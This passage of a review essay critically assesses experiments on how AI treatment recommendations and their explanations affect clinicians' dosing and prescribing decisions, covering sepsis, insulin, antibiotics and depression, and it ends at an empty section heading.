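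The shift also counts an increase of 50 mL/h and a decrease of 50 mL/h as the same, so it doesn't show whether doctors moved towards the program's dose or away from it. Even if advice had no effect, the shift would be above zero, because the average doses of two groups of doctors differ by chance. If individual doses vary with a standard deviation of 100 mL/h, the averages of two groups of ten doctors will typically differ by about 36 mL/h. This may help explain why the 70 mL/h shift produced by other doctors' doses was far from statistically significant. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that AI advice had more influence than peers' doses, but their p-values compare each condition with no advice, not with each other.

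Recommending a higher dose than doctors would otherwise have given also made prescriptions vary more from doctor to doctor, while recommending a lower dose made them vary less. Perhaps only some doctors were willing to follow advice to give more. Doses also can't fall below zero, so low recommendations leave less room for disagreement. A hospital that introduced such a program to make treatment more uniform might therefore make it less uniform for some patients.

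The explanation itself was weak. It listed the five measurements on which a patient was closest to the average for her state. If the woman's temperature happened to equal the average for state 412, temperature could top the list even if it had no bearing on her noradrenaline. Her temperature might not even explain why she was in state 412, since the neighboring states could have the same average. Doctors would have had more use for the measurements on which a patient differed from her group. Several doctors said the listed measurements did not seem physiologically plausible.

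Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that this was a basic form of explanation. They add that the doses came without any range or measure of confidence, that the doctors were a convenience sample, and that the doctors could not give some fluid and see how the patient responded. The doctors may already have accepted as much of the advice as they ever would before they saw any explanation, or they may have settled early into a habit of using or ignoring the list. They spent an average of 83 seconds on cases with the explanation and 79 on cases with the doses alone, so they probably did not study the explanation for long.

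Afterwards, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness at about 2 on a scale of 1 to 5. Doctors in training preferred the idea of seeing peers' doses and the AI's doses together, which they rated at 2.98. The ratings of the explanations did not predict how closely a doctor followed the explained advice, so Nagendran and colleagues doubt that self-reports validly measure an explanation's effect. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) supports their doubt, because rated usefulness in that experiment did not match the attention doctors paid to the explanations.

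Their doubt is reasonable, but the lack of correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because a doctor might have found an explanation useful when it gave her a reason to reject the advice. Enthusiasm for AI and years of experience were also poor predictors of who would follow the program's advice. The strongest of these associations explained less than 1% of the variation.

A newer experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), tries to address the lack of a known correct answer by estimating one. Critical-care physicians chose treatments for written cases, and the researchers compared how often they picked one that a model estimated to be optimal with how often they would have done so by always agreeing with the AI. The researchers also sorted the choices into those the AI had mentioned, neighboring doses, and all others,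 so that physicians who used the advice as a starting point weren't simply counted as rejecting it.

This is a better design than measuring shifts alone, but the score measures improvement only if the estimated optimum is right. The outcomes are simulated, and off-policy estimates for sepsis have been wrong before. A physician who rightly departed from the "optimal" dose because of something missing from the model's data would get a lower score.

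### Insulin and antibiotics

For insulin, researchers can at least ask specialists to agree on a reference dose, as He, Ying and colleagues (2026) did for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. They describe their program as a deep-learning model that predicts doses, not a reinforcement-learning recommender, although they cite their own earlier reinforcement-learning system as its source. A version has been running in a Shanghai hospital since December 2022.

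Eight clinicians chose doses for all 40 patients three times, with at least a week between rounds. They worked first without AI, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanation used an extension of Shapley values to list the measurements, and pairs of measurements, that had moved the dose up or down. The error in the table is the average distance from the dose that a panel of three endocrinologists recommended.

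| Help available | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians were significantly more accurate than without AI only when they saw both the AI's dose and an explanation. He and colleagues infer that explanations may sometimes be indispensable, but their figures don't support this. The dose alone cut the error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation cut it by a further 0.12. The difference in accuracy between these two conditions was not statistically significant. Every clinician also saw the explanations last, on a third attempt at the same case. He and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order could have had a minor effect, but a control group that chose the doses three times without AI might have shown a larger one.

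Clinicians with one to three years of experience became more confident and more accurate, while the more experienced group became more confident with almost no change in accuracy. This could be dangerous, because a doctor who feels surer of the same dose may be less likely to ask a colleague.

The reference answer makes this study more informative than one that measures only influence, but that answer is still an opinion. The program had learned from experts' doses, so copying it should bring a junior doctor closer to an expert panel. Nobody tested whether the doses chosen with the explanation improved patients' blood sugar.

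How the researchers improved their explanations also raises a problem of faithfulness. In one example, a patient's insulin before lunch had dropped from 6 units to 3, and his blood sugar after lunch had then risen. According to the original explanation, this combination lowered the next recommended dose, which is medically backwards. The researchers added constraints that penalized explanations that contradicted medical knowledge, and the same combination then appeared to raise the dose. Across 40 cases, the share of explanation items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%.

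But the constraints changed only the explanation, not the program that chose the dose. If the program really did respond to rising blood sugar in the wrong direction, the new explanation hid a fault that the original had revealed. Experts' approval of the new explanation cannot show whether it corrected a mistake in the original or hid one in the program.

He and colleagues also tried false explanations in ten cases. They kept the AI's dose but shuffled the measurements and their supposed effects, without telling the clinicians. The benefit, a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and sometimes turned into a loss, especially for junior doctors. The combined score doesn't separate worse dosing from lower confidence, but the result suggests that doctors read explanations when an experiment puts them on the screen.

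Doctors in a hospital may never open an AI's explanations. In the insulin program's interface, they have to click a button to see one. Bolton and colleagues made explanations optional in an experiment on antibiotics, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 and summarized in CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025). They asked 42 clinicians from 23 British hospitals to decide, in 12 cases, whether a patient on intravenous antibiotics could safely switch to oral treatment. Clinicians opened the AI's explanation in 9% of the cases that offered one. Even if one in five of those openings corrected a decision, explanations would correct fewer than two decisions in every hundred.

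The clinicians rated the system as easy to use, and most said they would use it if they could. In most cases, they made similar decisions with and without it, and they were generally able to ignore incorrect advice. The main change was that they were significantly more likely to keep a patient on intravenous treatment when the system recommended it, which fits the caution many described in interviews. Half of them disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, although the group switched fewer patients off intravenous treatment when it had the system.

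This caution can't be attributed to the AI alone, because the clinicians also saw recommendations from a separate program based on guidelines. The experiment also can't show how the explanations affected the clinicians who opened them. Clinicians probably open an explanation when they are already unsure, so comparing them with everyone else would confuse the effect of the explanation with the difficulty of the case.

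### Explanations that persuade

Some explanations do have a large influence. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025) tested 63 surgeons and physicians on orders for blood products before surgery. They made each decision before and after seeing the program's advice, which came alone, with a chart of Shapley values, or with a clinical explanation. A common measure for such before-and-after designs is the *weight of advice*:

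$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final order}-\text{first order}}{\text{advised order}-\text{first order}}$$

If a surgeon plans to order two units of blood, the program advises four, and she then orders three, the weight is 0.5. Among senior staff, the average weight rose from 0.34 with the advice alone to 0.57 with the chart, and to 0.73 with the chart and a clinical interpretation. Explanations can therefore influence doctors' decisions, and the near-zero result for the AI Clinician may have had a lot to do with its list of near-average measurements.

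The weight would be just as high if two units had been correct and the surgeon had abandoned that answer because of a convincing paragraph. The rationales that language models write for sepsis doses could also lead doctors to abandon a correct dose.

Measures of acceptance can also miss benefits. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) object to judging medical AI by trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. Doctors often follow part of a recommendation, or respond to it by doing something else. Suppose the noon advice to give the woman half a litre of fluid had prompted her doctor to order the ultrasound that revealed her weak heart. The doctor would have rejected the dose, but the advice would still have helped the patient.

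Sivaraman and colleagues want experiments to resemble clinical work more closely and to measure what clinicians are ultimately trying to achieve. They are right, but researchers who can count any kind of benefit will usually find one. Their advice to choose which behavior to measure before designing a realistic test of it reduces that risk. They also warn that findings about an AI in one role may not apply to another. An insulin study therefore can't establish how explanations affect prescribing in septic shock, where doctors have less time and no reference dose.

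### The missing trajectory experiment

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have randomized clinicians to see or not see a simulated patient trajectory before they chose a treatment. Such a trial would be the most direct test of whether roll-outs and "what if" courses help in patient care, and the closest studies were designed to test other things.

*CLARITY* (2025) describes a model that simulates how patients with brain tumors would fare under successive treatments and picks the sequence with the lowest predicted risk. Two medical experts compared the treatments it recommended with those the patients' doctors had chosen, without knowing which were which. They judged the model's choice equivalent or non-inferior in 60% of cases and preferred it in 35%. The experts rated treatments, so the comparison cannot show whether seeing the simulated courses would have changed their own decisions.

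The University of Virginia's *CDT Researchers Find the Future of Diabetes Management Isn't Automation* (2026) describes a trial in which people used simulations. For six months, 72 people with type 1 diabetes who used automated insulin delivery could try out decisions on a *digital twin*, a model of their own glucose and insulin. According to *Forecasting accuracy is not enough*, the trial was randomized and improved the time patients spent in their target glucose range and their longer-term blood sugar. But the users were patients, not doctors. The system also adjusted their treatment settings every two weeks, so the simulations may have contributed a lot to the improvement or nothing at all.

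Some evidence suggests that "what if" claims would be persuasive. In experiments described in *Imaginative Thought*, people made a choice and then learned that an AI system recommended the alternative. When the system added that earlier cases would have turned out worse under the option they had chosen, between a third and nearly half of them switched. A plain causal explanation, that earlier cases had gone well because of the recommended option, did not seem to have this effect. These people were not prescribing drugs, but the result is a reason for caution. If doctors were told that the woman who got worse under treatment A would have improved on B, many might be persuaded, although no data could confirm it.

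A useful trial would need cases with a known best treatment. Researchers could generate them with a simulator whose rules they had written, as Oberst and Sontag did to expose a bad policy. The recommendations would include both good and bad ones. One group of doctors would see only the recommended dose, another would also see how many similar patients had received it, and a third would see the dose with several roll-outs. The second group matters because doctors could find a chart of five simulated recoveries far more convincing than the six patient records behind it.

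Such a trial would have to be larger than most so far. Researchers would need about 385 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct choices from 50% to 60%. With 12 cases per doctor, that means at least 33 doctors in each group, and more in practice, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar.

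## Do explanations help doctors reject unsafe advice?

A major argument for showing explanations at the bedside is that they might protect patients from bad advice. For example, if the noon screen had shown that the large fluid dose was based on an old lactate value, the doctor of the woman with pneumonia could have refused the dose even without the ultrasound.

The eye-tracking study described below sets out the four steps of this argument. The doctor sees an unsafe recommendation, reads the explanation, notices that the reason is wrong or doesn't fit the patient, and rejects the advice. But she may skip the explanation, read it and find it plausible, or notice the flaw and still accept the dose because it looks ordinary.

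A test of the argument has to count rejections of safe advice too, since an explanation might only make doctors more suspicious in general.

### A simulated ward round

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite at Imperial College London. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, all represented by a mannequin with a working monitor, a paper chart and a handover note, while a researcher played the bedside nurse. The doctor examined the patient and prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw an AI system's doses on a large screen with four explanations. She could then change her prescription, and said whether she would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

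The researchers wrote all the recommendations attributed to the AI system, which did not exist. Each doctor got four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones. The unsafe ones were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a very large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure. The first recommendation was always safe, so that doctors would begin with some trust in the system. In a pilot, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

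| Response to the advice | Unsafe (76 trials) | Safe (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Would stop the AI's doses | 83% | 29% |
| Asked for a senior or second opinion | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid (mL/h) | 40 | 80 |
| Average change in vasopressor (µg/kg/min) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Doctors clearly distinguished safe from unsafe advice. The often-quoted figure of 92%, given in the abstract as the share of clinicians who rejected unsafe advice, includes doctors who would have let the unsafe doses run but asked for a senior opinion. The reported percentages correspond to doctors stopping 63 of 76 unsafe recommendations and asking for help in seven of the other 13 trials. Seven out of 13 is 54%, about the same as the rate of requests after unsafe advice in general, so asking for help is weak evidence that these seven doctors had noticed the danger. A senior colleague would probably have caught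 the error, but the experiment did not test that.

The 29% rejection rate for safe advice matters too. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, hopefully a far larger share than in a hospital. If only two in 100 recommendations were unsafe and doctors responded in the same way, they would reject about 30 in 100, and fewer than two of those would be unsafe. Some of the other rejections might still be reasonable, because a "safe" dose is not necessarily a good one.

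Doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of the 228 trials (46%). There was no comparison group that reconsidered its doses without seeing advice, so doctors might have made some of these changes anyway. They changed the vasopressor dose eight times as much after unsafe advice as after safe advice, partly because the unsafe doses were much further from what they had planned. The weight of advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. A doctor can therefore refuse to let a machine give a dangerous dose and still move her own prescription towards it. For the woman with pneumonia, who was on 0.10 at noon, a change of 0.08 would nearly double or nearly stop her noradrenaline. The doctors who moved furthest towards unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which is somewhat reassuring.

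After one of each doctor's two unsafe recommendations, a researcher playing the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. These had no effect in 95% of cases, but two junior doctors who had stopped an unsafe dose agreed to let it run. With only 38 doctors, the true rate of such reversals could be from under 1% to about 18%. A nurse whom the doctor knows and trusts might well be more persuasive.

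### Where the doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports what the doctors looked at in the same experiment. The doctors wore glasses with cameras that tracked their pupils, and 19 of the 38 produced usable recordings. Senior doctors made up 32% of these 19, compared with 55% of the whole group. The researchers measured attention by counting *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on something.

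The screen showed four explanations at once:

- a sentence about the difference in Q-value between the recommended dose and the alternatives
- the predicted change in short-term mortality if the dose changed
- the five most important measurements
- the three past cases that had most influenced the program's training

On average, doctors made 962 fixations on the AI screen when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. They made an average of 94 fixations on the explanations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, but this difference was not statistically significant. They also did not look back at the chart or the monitor significantly more often after unsafe advice. It seems the dose itself alarmed them and they mostly kept looking at it.

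These figures don't show that doctors ignored the explanations. Fixations on them rose from 75 to 94, a 25% increase, which is not very far below the 37% increase for the whole screen. If we treat the two sets of trials as independent, the published intervals suggest the true difference could be anything from about four fewer fixations to 42 more. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few doctors to detect a difference. Fixations are also a poor measure of understanding, since a doctor may grasp a mortality figure at a glance but stare at a list of measurements because it confuses her.

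The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but gave the influential past cases only 1.4. The low rating counts against the view that such records should be shown on the screen because a doctor can check them.

### What the experiment could not test

Every doctor saw the explanations, so nobody knows whether doctors would have stopped more or fewer unsafe doses without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 83% to 92% in the share of unsafe doses stopped, researchers would need about 210 unsafe trials with explanations and another 210 without. This experiment had 76 in total.

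The safe and unsafe versions of each case also came with identical explanations. Suppose one doctor sees advice to keep the woman's noradrenaline at 0.14, another sees advice to raise it to 1.0, and both read that blood pressure and lactate mattered most. The second doctor cannot find the fault by studying that list, because it would be the same for a sensible dose. She might notice that the list does not justify such a high dose, but she would hardly need it to recognise that the dose was too high. The eye-tracking data can therefore show at most whether alarmed doctors turn to explanations, not whether an explanation that exposed a bad reason would have helped.

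Doctors can also reject an extreme dose on sight. Their final vasopressor prescriptions differed from the AI's dose by an average of 0.30 µg/kg/min when that dose was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. An explanation would be more valuable for advice that looks ordinary, such as half a litre of fluid for a woman whose weak heart is missing from the program's data. Nagendran and colleagues chose extreme doses to find a lower limit on how often doctors follow dangerous advice. Doctors failed to stop 17% of the unsafe advice in this study, and they might let through considerably more if the errors were subtler.

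The researchers suggest a better experiment with six groups, in which doctors would get safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none. A similar experiment has been done on predicting school grades. Shafti, Derks and colleagues (2022), in *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations*, asked 167 online workers to estimate pupils' final grades and then revise their estimates after seeing an AI's prediction. The experiment used two AIs, one more accurate than the other. Some workers saw which facts about the pupil had driven the prediction, some saw the other AI's explanation, and the rest saw none.

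Nagendran and colleagues cite the study by Shafti and colleagues as evidence that explanations make advice more influential whatever their quality, so a bad explanation may never lead a person to reject the advice. The study's discussion supports that reading, but its results don't. With the more accurate AI, people changed their estimates significantly more when they saw no explanation than when they saw the right one. With the less accurate AI, people who saw the wrong explanation changed their estimates significantly less than the others did. They apparently noticed that something was wrong and gave the advice less weight, but their final estimates were still worse than those of people who saw the right explanation.

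Shuffled explanations also had an effect on the clinicians in the study by He and colleagues. But the recommended insulin dose was unchanged, so a clinician who distrusted it because of a bad explanation could have been rejecting good advice.

### Explanations for the wrong antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, compared wrong treatment advice with and without explanations. They gave 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, 17 written cases of depression and asked them to choose a drug. Five cases came without advice, and for the other 12 a simulated program made eight good recommendations and four bad ones.

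Clinicians saw the advice alone, with a placebo explanation that named only the type of data used, with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the advice, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as favoring sedating drugs for patients who sleep badly. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and the table shows the clinicians' average scores.

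| Help available | Score with good advice | Score with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Advice and placebo explanation | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Advice and four patient facts | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Advice and prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Without advice, the clinicians scored 0.357 on average. Bad advice lowered the average significantly, to 0.299, and good advice raised it to 0.384, which was not a significant gain. Good advice was twice as common, so the overall average with advice was 0.356, nearly the same as without it. The simulated program would have scored 0.667 by itself.

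Among the four forms of bad advice, only the one with patient facts led to a score significantly below 0.357. Jacobs and colleagues conclude that explanations can make over-reliance worse. This may be true, but the fair comparison is with bad advice alone, where clinicians scored 0.298, and no explanation clearly raised or lowered that score. The difference for patient facts was not significant, and the published intervals suggest that their effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.10 to a gain of 0.03. For the prescribing rules, which had the best score, the range is roughly from a loss of 0.04 to a gain of 0.10.

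If the rules did help, this may be because a doctor can check them against the patient without knowing anything about the program. One of the bad recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease related to high blood pressure. A list of facts from her history might make the drug look carefully chosen for her, whereas a rule against giving venlafaxine to such patients would give the doctor a reason to refuse it.

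Many clinicians largely ignored the advice, good or bad, so the explanations had less opportunity to affect their decisions. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it. The researchers also presented each recommendation as coming from a different model, so clinicians could not learn how much to trust any one model. Each clinician saw each type of explanation with only one bad recommendation.

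### Would better explanations work?

Defenders of explanations can fairly object that a list of measurements does little to help a doctor find an error. An explanation that points her to alternatives or to evidence against the advice might help more.

The most encouraging clinical evidence comes from Lee and Chew's *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*. Seven therapists and ten laypeople watched videos of stroke patients moving an arm and rated the movements with an AI's help. In one condition they saw the measurements that mattered most to the AI's rating, and in the other they also saw "what if" statements describing how those measurements would have to change for the AI to give a different rating. Unlike a counterfactual trajectory, these statements do not predict a patient's course. With the "what if" statements, therapists accepted 11 fewer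 wrong ratings and laypeople accepted 28 fewer.

The therapists also rejected six more correct ratings. In each condition they had seen 35 wrong ratings and 21 correct ones, so they rejected an additional 31% of the wrong ratings and 29% of the correct ones. Their suspicion had increased about equally for both. This helped because the researchers had picked cases in which the AI was wrong five times out of eight. If the AI were right 90% of the time and these rates held, therapists would catch three more errors in every 100 ratings but reject 26 more correct ones. The laypeople were more selective, rejecting an additional 56% of the wrong ratings and 13% of the correct ones. These are small numbers, and rating an arm movement is very different from choosing a dose in septic shock.

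A *contrastive explanation* gives the reasons for choosing one option over another. For the noon advice, it could explain why the program recommended more than 530 mL of fluid instead of the 100 mL the doctor had in mind. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations on 628 online participants, who were asked to pick the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. The explanations compared the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made.

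Participants learned more from contrastive explanations than from ordinary ones, later getting 47% of new cases right without help, compared with 39%. But both groups followed wrong advice 58% of the time, and people who made their own choice before seeing a contrastive explanation did so 59% of the time. Making people choose first has reduced over-reliance in other experiments. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that it failed here because people found an explanation of why their own answer was inferior especially persuasive.

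The test was hard for contrastive explanations because whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the explanation was wrong too. A sepsis program could instead compare its dose with the one doctors usually give, which would sometimes be the better choice. Contrastive explanations might work better in that case, but a doctor who saw only the program's reasons for preferring its own dose could just as easily be persuaded to reject the right one.

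A *counter-explanation* avoids this problem by giving reasons why the AI may be wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which such explanations reduced over-reliance more than supporting ones did. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also reports a reduction, even without a device that forces people to think harder. Explanations can therefore sometimes protect people from bad advice. For a sepsis recommender, a useful counter-explanation might be that the lactate measurement is old, that only nine similar patients received this dose, and that the program has no information about the patient's heart.

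Explanations that give reasons for following the advice look riskier. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions with and without a language model, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. When physicians were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 35% of the time with a supporting citation and 92% without one. The answers with and without citations may have concerned different questions, so the citations may not account for the whole gap. But *Fool Me Once?* (2024) also found severe over-reliance when clinicians received explanations in words. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) concludes from clinical studies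 that almost every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

Developers could instead hide advice that is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. Clinicians made the right treatment decision 50% of the time when they saw inaccurate predictions and 55% when the system withheld them, so withholding undid only part of the harm. It also made clinicians more likely to leave patients untreated who needed treatment. A sepsis program could withhold any dose with as little support as the noon recommendation, but its designers would have to make sure doctors did not take an empty screen to mean the patient needed no treatment.

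## How do clinicians use this information when they reason about a case?

An experiment that counts doses can show that a doctor departed from the advice, but not why. To find out, researchers watch clinicians at work, interview them, or ask them to *think aloud*, which means saying what they are considering as they work through a case.

Researchers can use these methods to learn when clinicians consider a piece of information and what they do with it, but not whether it improved the decision, because the groups are small and nobody treats the patient. Clinicians also don't notice everything that influences them, and they are probably more careful when talking a case through for a researcher than they would be on a night shift.

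### Taking part of the advice

In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud while reviewing four septic patients, using an interface built on a replica of the AI Clinician. The researchers picked moments when the program disagreed with what doctors had most often done for similar patients. For each drug, participants chose only whether to start or increase it, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged.

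Everyone saw four versions of the screen in the same order, each with a different patient:

- the patient's readings, with no advice
- the program's advice in a sentence
- the advice with a chart of Shapley values, showing which five measurements had done most to place the patient in her state
- the advice with five treatments ranked by Q-value, colored by how often doctors had chosen each one

Compared with the sentence alone, the Shapley chart raised the advice's rated usefulness by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale and its reported effect on confidence by 1.08 points. But agreement with the advice was about 42% (ten of 24 clinicians) in all three versions that included it, compared with 33% (eight of 24) without it. If we treat the decisions as independent, the true effect of the advice on agreement could be anywhere from a fall of 14 percentage points to a rise of 30.

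Clinicians also rated cases with the ranked treatments as harder than cases without AI, by 1.08 points. That version always came last, so the order could explain the difference. But one physician's comments suggest that the version itself made cases harder. The physician had assumed that the advice depended on central venous pressure but found a change in blood urea on the chart instead, and it took effort to guess why.

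The transcripts show why agreement is a poor measure of how clinicians used the advice. Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout, and two accepted some part of it every time. Three either accepted all of the advice or decided for themselves. The largest group, 12 clinicians, negotiated. In 14 of their 36 decisions they followed the advice on one drug but not the other, and in 12 they weighed the recommended dose. One wanted to try fluid first and add noradrenaline if the patient hadn't responded within a couple of hours. In a simple count of agreement, this would be a rejection, although the patient might still get the recommended treatment two hours later.

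Negotiators rated the advice more useful than other clinicians did (4.6 versus 2.8), and the researchers think negotiating comes closest to appropriate reliance. They may be right, but negotiating has a drawback that the clinicians could not see. A doctor who accepts the fluid but refuses the vasopressor has chosen a different combination of treatments. That combination has its own Q-value, and perhaps few patients in the records received it.

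Some of the resistance came from the program's design. Its third fluid level was 75 mL over four hours, which one physician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Several physicians did not want to commit to a risky treatment for four hours, because they would normally check the effect of fluid within an hour or two. Eleven wanted a bedside test before deciding, such as an ultrasound or raising the patient's legs. Raising the legs sends blood towards the heart and shows whether more fluid is likely to help. The program had no access to such tests.

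### Eight kinds of information

A screen with a recommendation, a chart and a count of past patients can influence a doctor in several ways at once. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, tried to separate these effects. They joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then had 25 physicians in specialist training think aloud over four complex sepsis cases, three with AI and one without. The AI program found the 100 most similar patients in MIMIC-IV and displayed facts about their treatment and outcomes. It was not a reinforcement-learning recommender.

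The researchers built seven displays from eight kinds of information.

| Information on the screen | What doctors did with it |
|---|---|
| Measurements on which the patient was most like the similar patients | Nothing that the researchers could observe |
| Measurements on which the patient differed most | Looked again at signs that didn't fit together |
| Risk of dying, or of needing a vasopressor | Felt surer of a plan, or gave a small test dose if the risk was moderate |
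| Whether the risk differed under a particular plan | Chose between plans they already had in mind |
| How often doctors had chosen a plan | Felt reassured, or doubted their own plan |
| Whether most doctors had chosen the same plan | Followed the majority, or concluded that there was no single right answer |
| The mere mention of a plan | Considered it |
| A plan presented as the best | Accepted it, adapted it or argued against it |

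The first row is consistent with the earlier experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which a list of near-average measurements made almost no difference to doses. Doctors seem to want to know what is unusual about a patient.

The clearest example of influence came from simply mentioning a treatment. A patient the researchers called Richard, a man in his seventies on two vasopressors, needed more and more oxygen, possibly because of excess fluid. Every display for him mentioned diuretics. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. With groups this small, chance alone would produce such an uneven split about 7% of the time. The doctors gave differing accounts of how much the AI had affected them, so the pattern shows up only across the group.

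Nobody knows whether diuretics would have helped Richard. His own doctors had given no fluid and continued both vasopressors. The displays may have reminded doctors of a good option, but a display that mentioned a bad option could have influenced them in the same way. A chart of a simulated course on diuretics also mentions the drugs, so it could change what doctors prescribe even if every value on it were wrong.

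Information can also lead a doctor away from the program's preference. The program favored giving no fluid to Deborah, a woman in her sixties with low blood pressure. One display listed her history of heart-valve disease as unusual, but her latest heart scan showed no significant valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw this display spent extra time on the contradiction, decided the old problem had resolved, and concluded she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six doctors without AI gave her more than a litre.

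### Rare plans and missing answers

In four cases, doctors visibly began to doubt a plan because few others had chosen it. One doctor wanted to stop a patient's fluids and give diuretics, selected that plan on the screen, and said that "pretty much nobody did that". The doctor then looked for another way to deal with the excess fluid.

A second look at a rare plan may help the patient. But how often doctors chose a plan doesn't show whether it is rare because they know it is dangerous or because it wasn't the habit at one Boston hospital. Some of the clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* were wary for this reason, fearing that showing common choices would teach beginners common mistakes.

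Doctors can also take a fact about one drug as advice about another. Esther was in her eighties, with low blood pressure and failing lungs, and many doctors were undecided between fluid and a vasopressor. Those who were shown, accurately, that most doctors had not given a vasopressor to similar patients all chose fluid, though the display contained no evidence in favor of it. Fluid could have put her on a ventilator, and her own doctors had given her a diuretic instead of either treatment.

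The interactive screens often gave no estimate for a plan, because they required at least ten of the 100 similar patients to have received it. The model distinguished 12 combinations of treatment, so each was given to only about eight of those patients on average, and gaps were inevitable. One doctor thought this display had the most potential, but complained that "it just never really provided an answer". Lowering the threshold would not help much, because even with ten patients, two deaths are compatible with a true risk of death anywhere from 3% to 56%.

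Missing estimates can also influence a doctor's decision. One physician planned to give Richard no fluid and stop his second vasopressor. The screen had too few patients to assess that plan, but it did have estimates for plans that included fluid or diuretics. Of these, diuretics had the lowest predicted mortality. The doctor gave diuretics and kept both vasopressors, while calling diuretics for a patient on vasopressors "bold". No estimate had shown that the original plan was worse.

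### Did it lead to better choices?

Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure the quality of the doctors' decisions, but several of the same researchers did in a larger experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. It involved 228 physicians and six cases, including those of Richard, Deborah and Esther. Five specialists rated every option without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if no other option for that patient had a higher rating. Richard's case was among the three that took the specialists the most discussion.

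| Display | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if doctors had always followed the display |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No display led to significantly better or worse choices than having no AI. Showing a single recommendation led to significantly better choices than showing options to avoid, though only just (p = 0.049) in the preregistered analysis, which used the specialists' full seven-point ratings.

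Doctors did surprisingly well with such poor advice. The researchers attribute this to doctors adapting the advice, which resembles the negotiation they had seen in 2023. When the single recommendation was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it on the treatment grid, compared with 25.5% without AI. Those neighboring treatments were optimal far more often than choices further away. Seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of them had seen the single recommendation.

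The evidence that some doctors adapted bad advice into better choices is suggestive at best, because the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data and the increase in neighboring choices was not significant. Other doctors simply followed bad advice. Doctors chose the exact recommendation more often than they would have unaided, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor.

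Offering doctors several options may not preserve their independence. Doctors shown a list of treatments picked one of them 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% without AI, and again the quality of the list made no significant difference to the shift. One participant found it frustrating to get "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A screen showing simulated courses under three treatments would also be a list of options, and the charts would make it more persuasive.

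### What nurses and doctors asked for

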